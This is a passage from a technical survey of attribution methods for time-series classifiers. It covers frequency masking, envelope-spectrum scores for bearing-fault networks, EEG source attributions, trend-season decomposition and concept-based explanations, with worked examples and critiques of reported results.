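Frequencies can be deleted with the same procedure if one transforms the signal first. A zero also has a clearer meaning there: the signal lacks this oscillation. FreqRISE, the masking method from the four-frequency task, needs only a signal, an invertible transform and a classifier whose outputs it can read. Each round multiplies the coefficients by a random mask M of zeros and ones and yields one output y for the class of interest. After Q rounds in which each coefficient had a probability p of staying, the score of bin k is

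Rₖ = 1/(pQ) · Σ y · M(k)

which estimates the average output when bin k is present. There is no objective to optimise.

For the cosine detector with p = ½, the output is 250 when the mask keeps bin 50 and its mirror image, and 0 otherwise. Bin 50 therefore scores 250. Every other bin scores 125, because half of the masks that keep that bin also keep bin 50. This is why unused frequencies never score zero in FreqRISE maps. With 3,000 masks, chance moves the scores of unused frequencies by about 4, so bin 50 stands out clearly.

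Masking samples gives a very different result from masking frequencies. With half the samples masked at random, the average output is about 63. A crest scores 62.9 and a sample at a zero crossing scores 62.6, but each score varies by about 1.2 by chance. A map made with 3,000 masks would be almost pure noise, and it would take about 60,000 masks to reduce the noise to the size of the largest difference between scores.

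Brüsch and colleagues tested the method on AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of spoken digits by 60 speakers. One network identified the digit with 96.9% accuracy and another the speaker's gender with 98.6%. For each map, they deleted the highest-scoring 5% to 50% of the features and summarised the remaining probability of the true class in one number. Lower values mean that the map found features the network needed:

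| Method | Digit: time | Digit: frequency | Digit: time-frequency | Gender: time | Gender: frequency | Gender: time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Random masks | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

Random masking improved greatly when it moved from time to frequency, but the other two methods show no such pattern. For digits, Integrated Gradients did better on samples than on frequencies, and its result of 0.121 on samples was close to the 0.119 of random masking on frequencies. The best result for digits, 0.076, came from scoring time and frequency together, which makes sense because a spoken digit is a sequence of sounds. For a speaker's gender, which shows mainly in the pitch of the voice, adding the time axis did not help random masking.

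Each of these maps took 10,000 masks, so the network had to run 10,000 times for one recording. Brüsch and colleagues found that fewer masks are enough to show the relevant parts, but the irrelevant parts take more masks to stabilize. Users also have to choose how finely to divide the frequency axis, and there is no established rule for this.

### Ringing, and filters that avoid it

Deleting one frequency changes every sample, and deleting one sample changes every frequency. In a recording of 1,000 samples that is silent except for a single click of height 1, removing frequency bin 50 and its mirror image subtracts a cosine of height 0.002 from the entire window, including the part before the click. Removing a whole band with a sharp cutoff produces stronger ripples, known as ringing or the Gibbs phenomenon.

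Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) show in *FLEXtime* that setting frequency bins to zero can create artificial oscillations. They took a recording of a man saying "one" and kept only the frequencies from 124 to 130 Hz, once by zeroing all other bins and once with an ordinary band-pass filter. The oscillations from zeroing were most visible in the first 2,800 of the 8,000 samples. The filter did not create them, because its effect extends only over its own length.

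FLEXtime therefore splits the signal with a bank of L band-pass filters and learns a weight mₗ between 0 and 1 for each band. It adds up the weighted bands, feeds the sum to the network, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

−y · log yₘ + max((1/L) · Σ mₗ − r, 0)

Here y is the original probability of the class and yₘ is its probability for the weighted signal. The first term keeps the prediction intact. The second penalises an average weight above r, usually 5 to 15%, which forces the method to discard most bands. Unlike FreqRISE, FLEXtime needs access to the network's gradients.

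FLEXtime and FreqRISE located the relevant frequency bands about equally well on artificial signals with content in up to ten of 32 bands, four of which determined the class. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, was 0.90 for FLEXtime, 0.94 for FreqRISE and 0.62 for Integrated Gradients. Ringing evidently did not harm FreqRISE in this test. FreqMask, a learned mask that alters single frequency bins, scored only 0.10. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that FLEXtime does better than FreqMask because it has far fewer weights to optimise.

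They also tested six tasks on real recordings. The next table gives the average probability of the true class when the network receives only the 10% of frequencies that each method scored highest, so higher is better:

| Method | Gender | Digit | Movement | Epilepsy | Heartbeat | Sleep stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
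| FreqRISE | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| FLEXtime | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

FLEXtime was the best or close to the best on every task, but its lead was clear only on digits and, against FreqRISE, on sleep stages. Brüsch and colleagues had tuned its filters for this same measure on separate validation signals. The epilepsy and heartbeat tasks separate the methods poorly, since a random choice of frequencies gives more than 0.8. Every method in the comparison scored frequencies, so the experiment cannot show whether frequencies explain these networks better than samples do.

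In the sleep task, FLEXtime's map had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz when averaged over many recordings of brain activity in the second stage of sleep. The 13 Hz peak matches sleep spindles, short trains of waves at 12 to 14 Hz that experts use to recognise this stage. The other marker is the K-complex, a single large wave that occurs at a particular moment. FLEXtime's map has no time axis, so it cannot show when K-complexes occur.

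Filters also have drawbacks. Brüsch and colleagues used 128 filters for the digit task. Each band is about 31 Hz wide, so the map cannot separate two pitches within a band. The bands also might not add up exactly to the original signal, so the network may receive a slightly altered recording even when every weight is 1.

### Deleting patches of time and frequency

Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, delete a frequency only during part of the signal. Their framework, SpectralX, applies the short-time Fourier transform in pieces of 16 samples that overlap by half. It then alters some of the coefficients, transforms them back and runs the classifier. LIME, SHAP or random masking can choose which coefficients to alter. Chung and colleagues add a method of their own, which draws 2,000 random masks per round and proceeds in two ways:

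- Deletion starts from the real signal and replaces ten random time-frequency entries with "background", which comes from the steadiest strong frequency band of the signal.
- Insertion starts from the background and restores ten random entries of the real signal.

An entry's score is the average change in the class probability over the masks that included it. The combined version computes

|0.2 · insertion score − 0.8 · deletion score|

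keeps the entry with the highest value and starts the next round with the remaining entries. It pools all test signals of a class, which saves computation but gives one explanation for the class and none for a particular signal.

An artificial dataset shows why both axes can matter. One class has a slow oscillation at the start and a fast one at the end, and another has them in reverse order. Neither a map over time nor a map over the full frequency axis could separate the classes, because both have the same important times and contain the same two frequencies.

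For real data, Chung and colleagues used nine public datasets and three classifiers. They removed the single most important feature, either a stretch of 16 samples or a time-frequency entry, and measured the fall in the class probability:

| Method | Time | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| Random masks | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Deletion | 0.148 | 0.149 |
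| Combined | 0.147 | 0.154 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that time-frequency explanations are better, but the differences are at most 0.008, while the standard deviations across classifiers run from 0.02 to 0.08. They argue that blanking 16 samples removes all frequencies at once, so an equal fall from removing one frequency range suggests a more precise explanation. That is a reasonable argument for precision, but it also means that the two columns show the effects of different interventions.

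The results for single datasets give another reason to doubt the small advantage. In 12 of the 13 rows, the value for the Ford A data is exactly 0.020 above the value for an unrelated dataset of yoga poses, and the value for Ford B is exactly 0.010 below it. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same amounts so often, so the advantage deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

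Chung and colleagues also report that time-frequency explanations changed less than explanations in time when they added noise. About 70% of the top features stayed the same, compared with 58% for explanations in time. But they added noise to the samples when testing explanations in time, and to the sizes of the time-frequency coefficients when testing time-frequency explanations. They suggest that the two kinds of noise may differ in strength.

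### Deleted frequencies can create evidence too

Removing bin 50 and its mirror image lowers the cosine detector's output by 250, and removing any other bin changes nothing. The effects of single deletions add up exactly to the output because this detector uses only one frequency. The problems of double counting and redundancy return when a model combines several frequencies.

When a bearing's outer ring is damaged, the repeated strikes on it produce many lines 75 Hz apart in the spectrum. Removing one line leaves the others with the same spacing, so a network can still recognise the fault and the line gets a low importance score. Removing every second line leaves lines 150 Hz apart, which correspond to bursts twice as frequent as the real ones. Random masks usually leave irregular gaps between the lines, which produce bursts unlike those of any bearing in the training data. The spacing between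 lines, like the interval between bursts, depends on several features, so deleting any one of them does not remove it.

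## Bearing faults: scores in the envelope spectrum

Engineers use the *envelope spectrum* to examine a damaged bearing because it has a separate entry for the strike rate, which no single line in the ordinary spectrum or burst in the recording contains. Decker and colleagues added this representation before the input of networks trained on raw vibration to check whether a network relies on the frequencies an engineer would look at.

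### From the ringing to the strike rate

Suppose the crack in the invented bearing makes the housing ring at 4,000 Hz, and each burst fades with τ = 1 millisecond. In the spectrum of the recording, the lines near 4,000 Hz are then about 280 times as tall as the line at 75 Hz. An engineer would have to read the strike rate from the spacing of the tall lines, but real bearings blur that spacing. *Helicopter gearbox bearing fault detection using separation techniques* (2017) notes that random slip of the rolling elements makes the true rate deviate slightly from the computed one. A line near 4,000 Hz is about the 53rd multiple of the strike rate. If the rate varies by 1% during the recording, this line smears over 40 Hz, more than half the distance to its neighbour, while a line at 75 Hz would smear over less than 1 Hz.

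Envelope analysis removes the ringing and keeps its outline. It starts with the Hilbert transform H, which delays every oscillation in a signal by a quarter of a cycle and so turns a cosine into a sine. The signal x and its Hilbert transform form a complex number, x + jH(x), at each instant. Its magnitude is the envelope e, and its angle r is the phase of the ringing.

A simple case is a 4,000 Hz tone that swells and fades 75 times a second:

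x(t) = (1 + cos(2π · 75t)) · cos(2π · 4000t)

Its ordinary spectrum has lines at 3,925, 4,000 and 4,075 Hz and nothing at 75 Hz. The Hilbert transform replaces the last cosine with a sine. Because cos² + sin² = 1, the fast oscillation cancels out of the magnitude, leaving the envelope 1 + cos(2π · 75t). The Fourier transform of this envelope has one line at 0 Hz, for the average level, and one at 75 Hz. The instrument maker Brüel & Kjær defines envelope analysis this way, as the frequency spectrum of the modulating signal. Real bursts start more abruptly than a cosine, so their envelope spectrum also has harmonics at 150 Hz, 225 Hz and further multiples of 75 Hz.

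The procedure has limits. Decker and colleagues show the envelope spectra of two recordings of real outer-ring damage, and only one has strong peaks at BPFO and its harmonics.

### The envelope as an extra layer

The envelope alone does not determine the signal, so a network trained on samples cannot run on it. Decker and colleagues solve this by storing the phase. Their mapping from the signal to the new description is

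z = F(|x + jH(x)|), r = angle of x + jH(x)

where F is the Fourier transform, and the way back is

x = F⁻¹(z) · cos(r)

The second formula is exact because the real part of any complex number is its magnitude times the cosine of its angle. Only the envelope spectrum z receives scores. The phase r, called the residual, stays constant.

Written out for one sample, the way back is

xₙ = cos(rₙ) · (1/N) · Σₖ zₖ · e^(2πjkn/N)

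When rₙ is held constant, each sample is a weighted sum of the envelope coefficients, so the mapping can be treated as an extra linear layer without bias at the front of the network. Every attribution method for networks still applies. The layer's weights contain cos(rₙ), so they differ between recordings.

The effect on the scores is easy to work out for Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference. Let cₙ be the average slope with respect to sample n, and let dₙ = cₙ · cos(rₙ). The score of envelope bin k is then

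Sₖ = Re(Yₖ · D̄ₖ)

where Yₖ and Dₖ are the Fourier coefficients of eₙ and dₙ, with the factor 1/√N. This is the earlier formula for frequency scores with one additional step. Multiplying by cos(rₙ) moves the network's response from the ringing frequency down to the rate at which that response rises and falls. The scores keep the same total as the per-sample scores, because eₙdₙ = xₙcₙ for every sample.

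In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022) score frequencies differently. They add artificial fault patterns to a machine's real signal, convert the results to ordinary spectra and train a network on those. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of the input that drive a convolutional network's last layers, then marks frequencies without any mapping. This method requires the developer to choose a basis before training, whereas the envelope mapping works on an existing network.

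### Two measures of agreement

An engineer knows in advance which envelope frequencies matter for an outer-ring fault, so it is possible to count how much of the attribution falls on them. Let I be the set of bins at BPFO and its harmonics. The *informative attribution share* is

IAS = Σ |φᵢ| over bins in I / Σ |φᵢ| over all bins

and the *informative signal-to-noise ratio*, in decibels, is

ISNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ φᵢ² over bins in I / Σ φᵢ² over all other bins)

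Decker and colleagues added the second measure because I is tiny compared with the whole spectrum, so many small scores elsewhere can lower the share. Suppose the bin at BPFO scores 10 and 5,000 other bins score 0.01 each. The share is only 10/60, or 17%, even though the score at BPFO is a thousand times as high as any other. The ISNR squares the scores, which gives the small ones little weight, and comes to 23 decibels in this example. Averaging either measure over many signals gives the whole network's *alignment* with expert reasoning.

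### Artificial damage in training, real damage in the test

The recordings come from a public benchmark that Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues introduced in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists 26 damaged and 6 healthy bearing states under four operating conditions, with 20 four-second recordings for each setting. Decker and colleagues used the six healthy bearings, six with artificially damaged outer rings, and five whose outer rings had failed in accelerated lifetime tests.

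They trained a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network (FCN) and an LSTM to tell healthy windows from faulty ones. The training set had 10,950 windows, all at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). About 52% were faulty, all with artificial damage. The first test used 4,059 windows of real damage instead of artificial damage. The second used 3,070 windows from healthy bearings and bearings with real damage, 45% of them faulty, at 900 rpm, a speed not included in the training set.

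A fourth classifier imitates an engineer. It computes the envelope spectrum and reports a fault if BPFO and its harmonics hold more than a certain share of the energy. The researchers chose this threshold separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which favours the baseline. Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, and recall is the share of faults that raise an alarm:

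| Classifier | Training: precision | recall | Real damage: precision | recall | 900 rpm: precision | recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| FCN | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| Envelope baseline | 0.949 | 0.815 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.844 |

The three networks perform almost equally on the training data but differ widely on real damage. At 900 rpm, the CNN and the LSTM raise hardly any false alarms but miss more than 40% of the faults. The FCN's precision is 0.487, little better than the 0.45 it would get by calling every window faulty. The baseline's F1 score at this speed is 0.74, about the same as the CNN's 0.73.

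To measure alignment, Decker and colleagues took 200 training windows and 200 windows at 900 rpm that the network being tested had classified as faulty. They scored the envelope spectrum with Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, LIME and GradSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over several reference inputs. On faults that the envelope baseline also detects, the CNN had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and the FCN. The networks rank in the same order by recall on real damage. At 900 rpm, alignment was low for all three networks, but clearly higher for the CNN and the LSTM than for the FCN.

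They also returned to the real fault whose per-sample scores they had found incomprehensible. In the envelope spectrum, the main spike in the CNN's scores is at BPFO. The FCN missed this fault, and its scores lie on several peaks unrelated to the characteristic frequencies. An engineer can use the CNN's scores as a reason to accept its diagnosis and the FCN's scores as a hint about what went wrong.

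### Three networks, one ranking

Decker and colleagues conclude that their framework can anticipate how well a network generalises, but three networks are weak evidence for this. Three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to generalisation would give the correct ranking one time in six. The result at 900 rpm adds little, because it covers the same three networks and the main finding is that the FCN is last again.

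Training performance also gives the same ranking. The F1 scores on the training data, calculated from the precision and recall in the table, are 0.995 for the CNN, 0.994 for the LSTM and 0.988 for the FCN. The difference of 0.001 between the CNN and the LSTM is too small to be a reason for choosing one over the other, and alignment separated the three networks more clearly. Still, the experiment cannot show that alignment predicts anything the training scores do not.

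Although there are thousands of windows, all the real damage comes from five bearings, so the performance figures are less certain than they appear. If each bearing contributed equally, one would account for 20% of the faults, and the 18.6% that the LSTM missed could come almost entirely from a single bearing it failed to recognise.

A stronger test would train perhaps thirty networks of one design from different random starts, keep those with similar training scores, and see whether alignment predicts their recall on real damage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Do RUL explanations hold up?*, 2026) study models that predict the remaining life of jet engines and, among other tests, check whether attributions agree across random starts. They warn that a heatmap that looks mechanically plausible is not yet an explanation an engineer can act on.

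### What the constant phase hides

The mapping rebuilds every signal with the same phase r, so each one rings at the same frequency as the original. The scores therefore cannot show whether the network's output depends on that frequency.

Suppose a model measures only the energy between 3,900 and 4,100 Hz. For the tone that swells 75 times a second, Integrated Gradients on the envelope spectrum gives two thirds of the score to 0 Hz and one third to 75 Hz. This wrongly suggests that the model uses the 75 Hz rate. Its output would be the same if the tone swelled 50 times a second, but would drop to zero if the housing rang at 6,000 Hz. Sharper bursts make the scores more misleading. For noise-free bursts with τ = 1 millisecond and a model that measures the energy of the whole signal, about 73% of the score would fall on BPFO and its next ten multiples. The scores would align very well with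 the fault frequencies even though the model does not measure strike rates.

High alignment shows that the strike rate is prominent in the signal and that the network responds to the bursts, but the network's output may not depend on the rate. The same ambiguity arose with the cosine detector and the energy model on a pure cosine. One can use the mapping to test whether the output depends on the rate, by moving the lines in the envelope spectrum to another rate, rebuilding the signal and running the network again.

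The ambiguity also affects the Paderborn finding that all three networks had much higher alignment on faults the baseline detects than on faults it misses. The baseline detects a fault by the energy at BPFO and its harmonics, and scores tend to be large where the signal has energy. So some of the gap would probably appear even for a network that did not use the strike rate.

Chen and colleagues designed CS-SHAP to score the pitch and the strike rate together. They take the short-time Fourier transform and square the magnitudes of its coefficients, which gives the energy at each ringing frequency as a curve over time. A second Fourier transform of each curve shows how often the energy recurs. Each score belongs to a pair of frequencies, such as "energy near 3,400 Hz that returns 108 times a second". Reconstructing the signal keeps the phases of the short-time transform fixed and requires a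 square root, so this mapping is not a linear layer.

In Case Western recordings of outer-ring damage, Chen and colleagues found ringing near 2,870 Hz and 3,400 Hz, both recurring at BPFO. Envelope scores marked BPFO but could not show which ringing contributed, whereas CS-SHAP attributed more to the ringing at 3,400 Hz. Scores on ordinary frequencies could not show the rate at which ringing recurred. Where ringing from an inner-ring fault and a ball fault overlapped near 3,300 Hz, these scores were a mix of positive and negative. Chen and colleagues had to infer the right answers for these recordings from the signals themselves, and they acknowledge that such validation often relies on subjective judgement.

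Describing a signal by pairs of frequencies produces many features, so Shapley values take a lot of computation. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature by averaging two changes in the model's output, one from removing the feature from the real signal and one from adding it to a background signal from the data. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of features instead of exponentially. With zeros as the background, the scores equal the Shapley values for a product of two inputs. For a product of three, each input gets ½ of the product instead of ⅓, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

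The second case does reveal evidence that a zero reference misses. Chen, Dong and colleagues simulated one fault with bursts at 100 Hz and another with bursts at 125 Hz. For a signal with the second fault, both the presence of the 125 Hz component and the absence of the 100 Hz component received credit. To save more time, they merge neighbouring bins into patches. Their largest patches are 80 Hz wide in the envelope spectrum, enough to cover both rates, and at that size the two contributions became indistinguishable.

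Unlike the version that Decker and colleagues use, their version of the envelope mapping also holds the average level and the phases of the envelope coefficients constant, and scores only the coefficients' sizes. For the swelling tone, the energy model's whole score would then fall on 75 Hz, because the average level, at 0 Hz, is no longer scored. The "envelope scores" reported in two studies can therefore be different quantities.

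### Four-hertz bins and a 2% tolerance

For the alignment measures, Decker and colleagues counted every envelope frequency within 2% of the BPFO or any of ten harmonics. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a BPFO of 76.32 Hz and a BPFI of 123.68 Hz for the Paderborn bearings at 1,500 rpm.

With bins 4 Hz apart, the 2% band around BPFO (76.32 Hz) runs from 74.8 to 77.8 Hz and contains only the 76 Hz bin. The shaft turns 25 times a second, so the third multiple of its speed is 75 Hz, which falls mainly into the same bin. A network that relied on a vibration that occurs three times per shaft turn would therefore appear to rely on the crack. The original recordings last 4 seconds and would allow bins 0.25 Hz apart, enough to separate the two lines. But 75 Hz is only 1.7% below BPFO, so it would still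 fall within the 2% band, and the same holds at every harmonic.

The band widens with each multiple, reaching nine bins at the last. In total, 51 of the 8,001 bins count as informative. A map with equal scores everywhere would have an IAS of 0.6% and an ISNR of −22 decibels, so these values, rather than zero, are the baseline for a network's results.

At 900 rpm, BPFO drops to 45.8 Hz and its band runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz. The nearest bins are at 44 and 48 Hz, so the band contains no bin. Unless the program also counts the nearest bin, the measure leaves out the main fault line. The number of informative bins falls to 31, which may explain part of the low alignment at this speed.

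### Faults that engineers cannot see

All three networks had a low IAS and a negative ISNR on training faults that the baseline misses. Decker and colleagues infer that the networks detect these faults from other characteristics. A network may have found a symptom that engineers overlook, or it may rely on something unrelated to the damage.

There is some evidence for the first possibility. On real damage, the baseline missed 24.9% of the faults and the CNN only 4.4%, so the CNN must have caught at least 82% of the faults that the baseline missed. It also raised far fewer false alarms. Its training data included no real damage, so something it learned from artificial cracks carried over to real faults. The FCN had equally low alignment on the hard training faults, but it missed 36% of the real ones.

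A network can also detect effects of the test rig. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, warn that a machine's vibration can change considerably with the torque on the screws that hold its bearings. Each Paderborn bearing had to be mounted separately, so healthy and damaged bearings may differ in their mounting as well as in their condition.

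Changing the shaft speed helps narrow down the cause, because the frequencies of rotating parts rise with speed and those of structural resonances do not. Mey and Neufeld map attributions by frequency and speed, then draw a second map with frequency in multiples of the shaft speed. Resonances form vertical lines in the first map, and rotating parts form them in the second. To test attribution methods, they built signals from one tone of rising frequency and two tones of constant frequency. In one class, they clipped the rising tone at ±0.7, which adds components at multiples of its frequency. A correct attribution map should highlight those components.

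For a hidden bearing fault, importance scores at frequencies that change with shaft speed would point to a rotating part. But scores at a constant frequency would be ambiguous, because the metal rings at the same frequency whether a crack or a loose mounting makes it ring.

### A theoretical value for comparison

Chen, Liu and colleagues object to attribution maps for fault diagnosis in general. They argue that theory provides no reference values to check a map against, so an expert usually has to look at the map and judge whether it is physically plausible. This is true of per-sample maps, since no theory predicts the score that the 4,212th sample of a recording should have.

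In the envelope spectrum, BPFO provides a physical reference for the scores. The bearing's geometry and the shaft speed determine it before anyone trains a network, so a program can compare it, in hertz, with the position of the highest score. The IAS and ISNR automate a comparison of this kind. The reference covers only the position of the scores, and theory doesn't determine whether a sound network should have a share of 20% or 80%. The measures can therefore rank networks, but they have no threshold for a passing result.

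Chen, Liu and colleagues prefer to have the network output a number that an engineer can check. Their system, DENet, outputs a fault class and an estimate of the characteristic frequency. If the class is "outer ring" but the estimate is far from BPFO, the diagnosis is suspect. On the Paderborn data, 0.03% of fault diagnoses were wrong when the estimate deviated by less than 5 Hz from the frequency expected for the predicted class, compared with 15.3% when it deviated by more than 20 Hz. The classifier's confidence predicted errors slightly better overall, but the deviation also revealed some errors made with high confidence. Among diagnoses with more than 99% confidence, 7 of 905 were wrong when the deviation exceeded 10 Hz, against 7 of 15,960 otherwise.

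The check covers only diagnoses of a fault, so in one run the deviation could not flag 182 faulty windows that the network classified as healthy. The estimate also does not explain the diagnosis, because it comes from a separate output that the researchers trained on the theoretical values, and the classifier may have used something else. An envelope attribution at least concerns the output that made the diagnosis. The windows last only 16 milliseconds, about 1.2 intervals between strikes, which is too short to measure a rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues presume that the estimate depends on the shape of the ringing.

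### A machine without a strike rate

Some machines have no characteristic frequency. A high-voltage circuit breaker opens once, in a fraction of a second, and its vibration is a sequence of single events. In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) recorded one breaker with three vibration sensors and a microphone. They weakened or tightened its spring and thinned the oil in its damper to imitate faults.

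In practice nobody has labels for such faults, so the researchers trained a network on healthy operations only and grouped all operations by the network's internal features. They then trained a small classifier to predict each operation's group, which gave Integrated Gradients an output to explain. The input for each sensor was a spectrogram of the first half second, with 128 frequency bands and 100 time steps, and the reference was the average healthy spectrogram.

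Each score had both a time and a frequency, but even experts found the raw maps hard to read. Hsu and colleagues therefore reduced each map to a "diagnostics matrix" of four frequency bands by five 100-millisecond intervals. Each cell keeps the highest of the 640 scores it covers, so a single outlier can determine its value, and the cells no longer add up to the change in output. The matrices for the two groups with a weak spring looked alike, with high scores in the top band between 100 and 300 milliseconds. The matrix for the degraded damper with a normal spring highlighted the same band and time range, where the spectrogram showed an additional vibration at about 200 milliseconds.

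As a check, they set up to 30% of the spectrogram entries to zero. Zeroing the highest-scoring entries changed the classifier's output more than zeroing random ones. This supports the raw scores but does not test the matrix. Also, a zero in a logarithmic spectrogram need not mean silence. To diagnose a weak spring from a highlighted cell, an engineer still has to know what the breaker's parts do 200 milliseconds after it starts to open.

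## Scores for components, sources and concepts

Hsu and colleagues computed many fine-grained scores for their circuit breaker, then merged them into larger cells. Other researchers choose larger units first, then score each one. A unit can be a source of brain activity, the trend of a series, or a named property such as "bursts recur at the outer-ring rate".

### Sources in a brain recording

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Every electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle tension and electrical noise. Independent component analysis (ICA) describes the voltage at electrode m as a weighted sum of sources:

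xₘ(t) = Σᵢ aₘᵢ · sᵢ(t)

Neither the weights aₘᵢ nor the sources sᵢ are known. ICA estimates both by looking for sources that are statistically independent of each other. It assumes as many sources as electrodes, so the mixture can be undone and redone exactly, and the method can serve as the transform in Cross-domain Integrated Gradients. With a reference of zero, the score of source i is

φᵢ = Σₜ sᵢ(t) · Σₘ aₘᵢ · gₘ(t)

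where gₘ(t) is the average slope of the output with respect to electrode m at time t. Leaving out the sum over t gives the source a score at every instant, which shows when it mattered.

Kechris and colleagues explained a transformer network that detects epileptic seizures. In one recording with 19 components, the highest-scoring component contained most of the seizure activity, a pattern of sharp waves about 4.5 times a second. The components with strong muscle activity received almost no credit. For a wider test, the researchers took the first window that the network classified as a seizure in each session. They then kept or deleted one component and measured the average change in the seizure probability:

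| Intervention | Highest-scoring component | Random component |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only this component | 0.0696 | 0.4396 |
| Delete only this component | 0.1776 | 0.0083 |

One component alone nearly preserved the network's output. But deleting it changed the probability by only 0.18 on average, so the other components often contained enough evidence too. In the example recording, the second component also showed some seizure activity. A random component is a weak baseline because many components contain mostly interference. Comparing the top component with the strongest one in the recording would have been a harder test.

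ICA also does not label the components, so someone who can read an EEG has to recognise the seizure among them. It assumes that the sources behave the same way throughout the recording, which can be only roughly true of a seizure because it is a sudden change in brain activity.

### Trend and season in a forecast

Seasonal-trend decomposition splits a series into a slow trend, a repeating season and a remainder, which add up to the original. The common version, STL, alternates between estimating the season and the trend. It estimates the season by fitting smooth curves to the values at the same point of each cycle, such as all Januaries, and the trend by fitting a smooth curve to what is left after removing the season. The user must supply the cycle length.

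Kechris and colleagues used STL to examine TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on a large collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. They gave it 512 values of an artificial series made of an exponential trend and two sinusoids. For the next value, STL attributed 7.5 units of the forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the season, both close to the truth. The forecast error grew from 0.2 for the next value to 2.14 further ahead. At that longer horizon, the trend's contribution was 21% off because the model underestimated the growth, and the season's was 5.1% off, so most of the error came from the trend. Per-sample scores for the same model mainly highlighted the last few input values.

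The percentages come from a single artificial series, and splitting the forecast itself into trend and season might have revealed the same weakness without any attribution. The finding does agree with a result for another forecaster, Chronos. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) quotes the Chronos developers, who found that their model predicted linear trends accurately but struggled with exponential ones.

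### Concepts as players

Components come out of an algorithm, and people have to work out afterwards what they mean. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, start from properties for which people already have words. They write a signal as

signal = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency)

and extract the parts from left to right. The trend is a straight line, the bias is the average of what remains, and the scale is the largest absolute value after that. A wavelet filter then separates slow changes from fast ones. "Variance" is a curve that tracks how strongly the fast part fluctuates over time, and "high frequency" is whatever is left. Since the parts recombine into the original signal, the method works on networks trained on raw signals.

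C-SHAP treats the six concepts as the players in a Shapley calculation. It replaces an absent concept with the same concept from a training example and averages the network's output over 100 such examples. Six concepts form only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so an exact calculation takes about 6,400 runs of the network.

Jutte and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, networks used three seconds of movement data from one axis of a sensor above the right knee to distinguish standing, walking, sitting and lying, with about 76% accuracy. Bias and scale scored highest, which is plausible because the average level reflects the angle of the leg and the scale reflects how much the leg moves. In the second task, networks used the pressure at the compressor outlet of a simulated jet engine to predict how many more cycles the engine would run. The trend scored highest. For one engine, per-sample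 SHAP scores were spread over the whole window and did not reveal the trend.

Neither task has a known correct explanation, and Jutte and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the explanations on users.

C-SHAP can distinguish the cosine detector from the energy model on a pure cosine, which neither per-sample nor frequency scores with a zero reference could do. Suppose the signal is the cosine at bin 50 with amplitude 1, and the training example that fills the gaps is a cosine at bin 80 with amplitude ½. To keep the calculation short, merge the last three concepts into one called "shape". The outputs are then:

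| Taken from the signal | Cosine detector | Energy model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 62.5 |
| Scale only | 0 | 250 |
| Shape only | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Scale and shape | 250 | 250 |

For the detector, the Shapley values are 156.25 for shape and 93.75 for scale. For the energy model, scale gets the entire change of 187.5 and shape gets zero. The scores differ because the replacement signal oscillates at another frequency, whereas a flat line of zeros has no frequency. But "shape" covers every frequency, so the scores do not show that the detector responds to bin 50.

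Mixing concepts from different examples can also create unrealistic signals. While someone sits still, the fast part of the signal may be mostly sensor noise. Combining it with the scale of a walking example amplifies the noise until it looks like violent shaking, and the network's response to that signal affects the scores.

The scores also depend on how one defines the concepts. Jutte and colleagues chose the filter threshold and window length by looking at plots, and they warn that extracting the parts in a different order may change the explanation considerably. When they split a movement signal into wavelet components instead, no single component represented the whole amplitude. The fastest component scored low, probably because the amplitude was spread over several components.

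### Concepts as directions inside the network

C-SHAP needs a formula that extracts each concept from the signal. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method from 2018 that became popular for image classifiers, needs only examples. It looks for the concept in the activations of one layer, the list a of numbers that the layer passes on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect examples with the concept and examples without it, and record the activations for both groups.
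2. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups. The *concept activation vector* v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the examples with the concept.
3. For each input x from the class of interest, compute the slope of the class score F in that direction, S(x) = ∇ₐF · v.
4. Report the share of inputs for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

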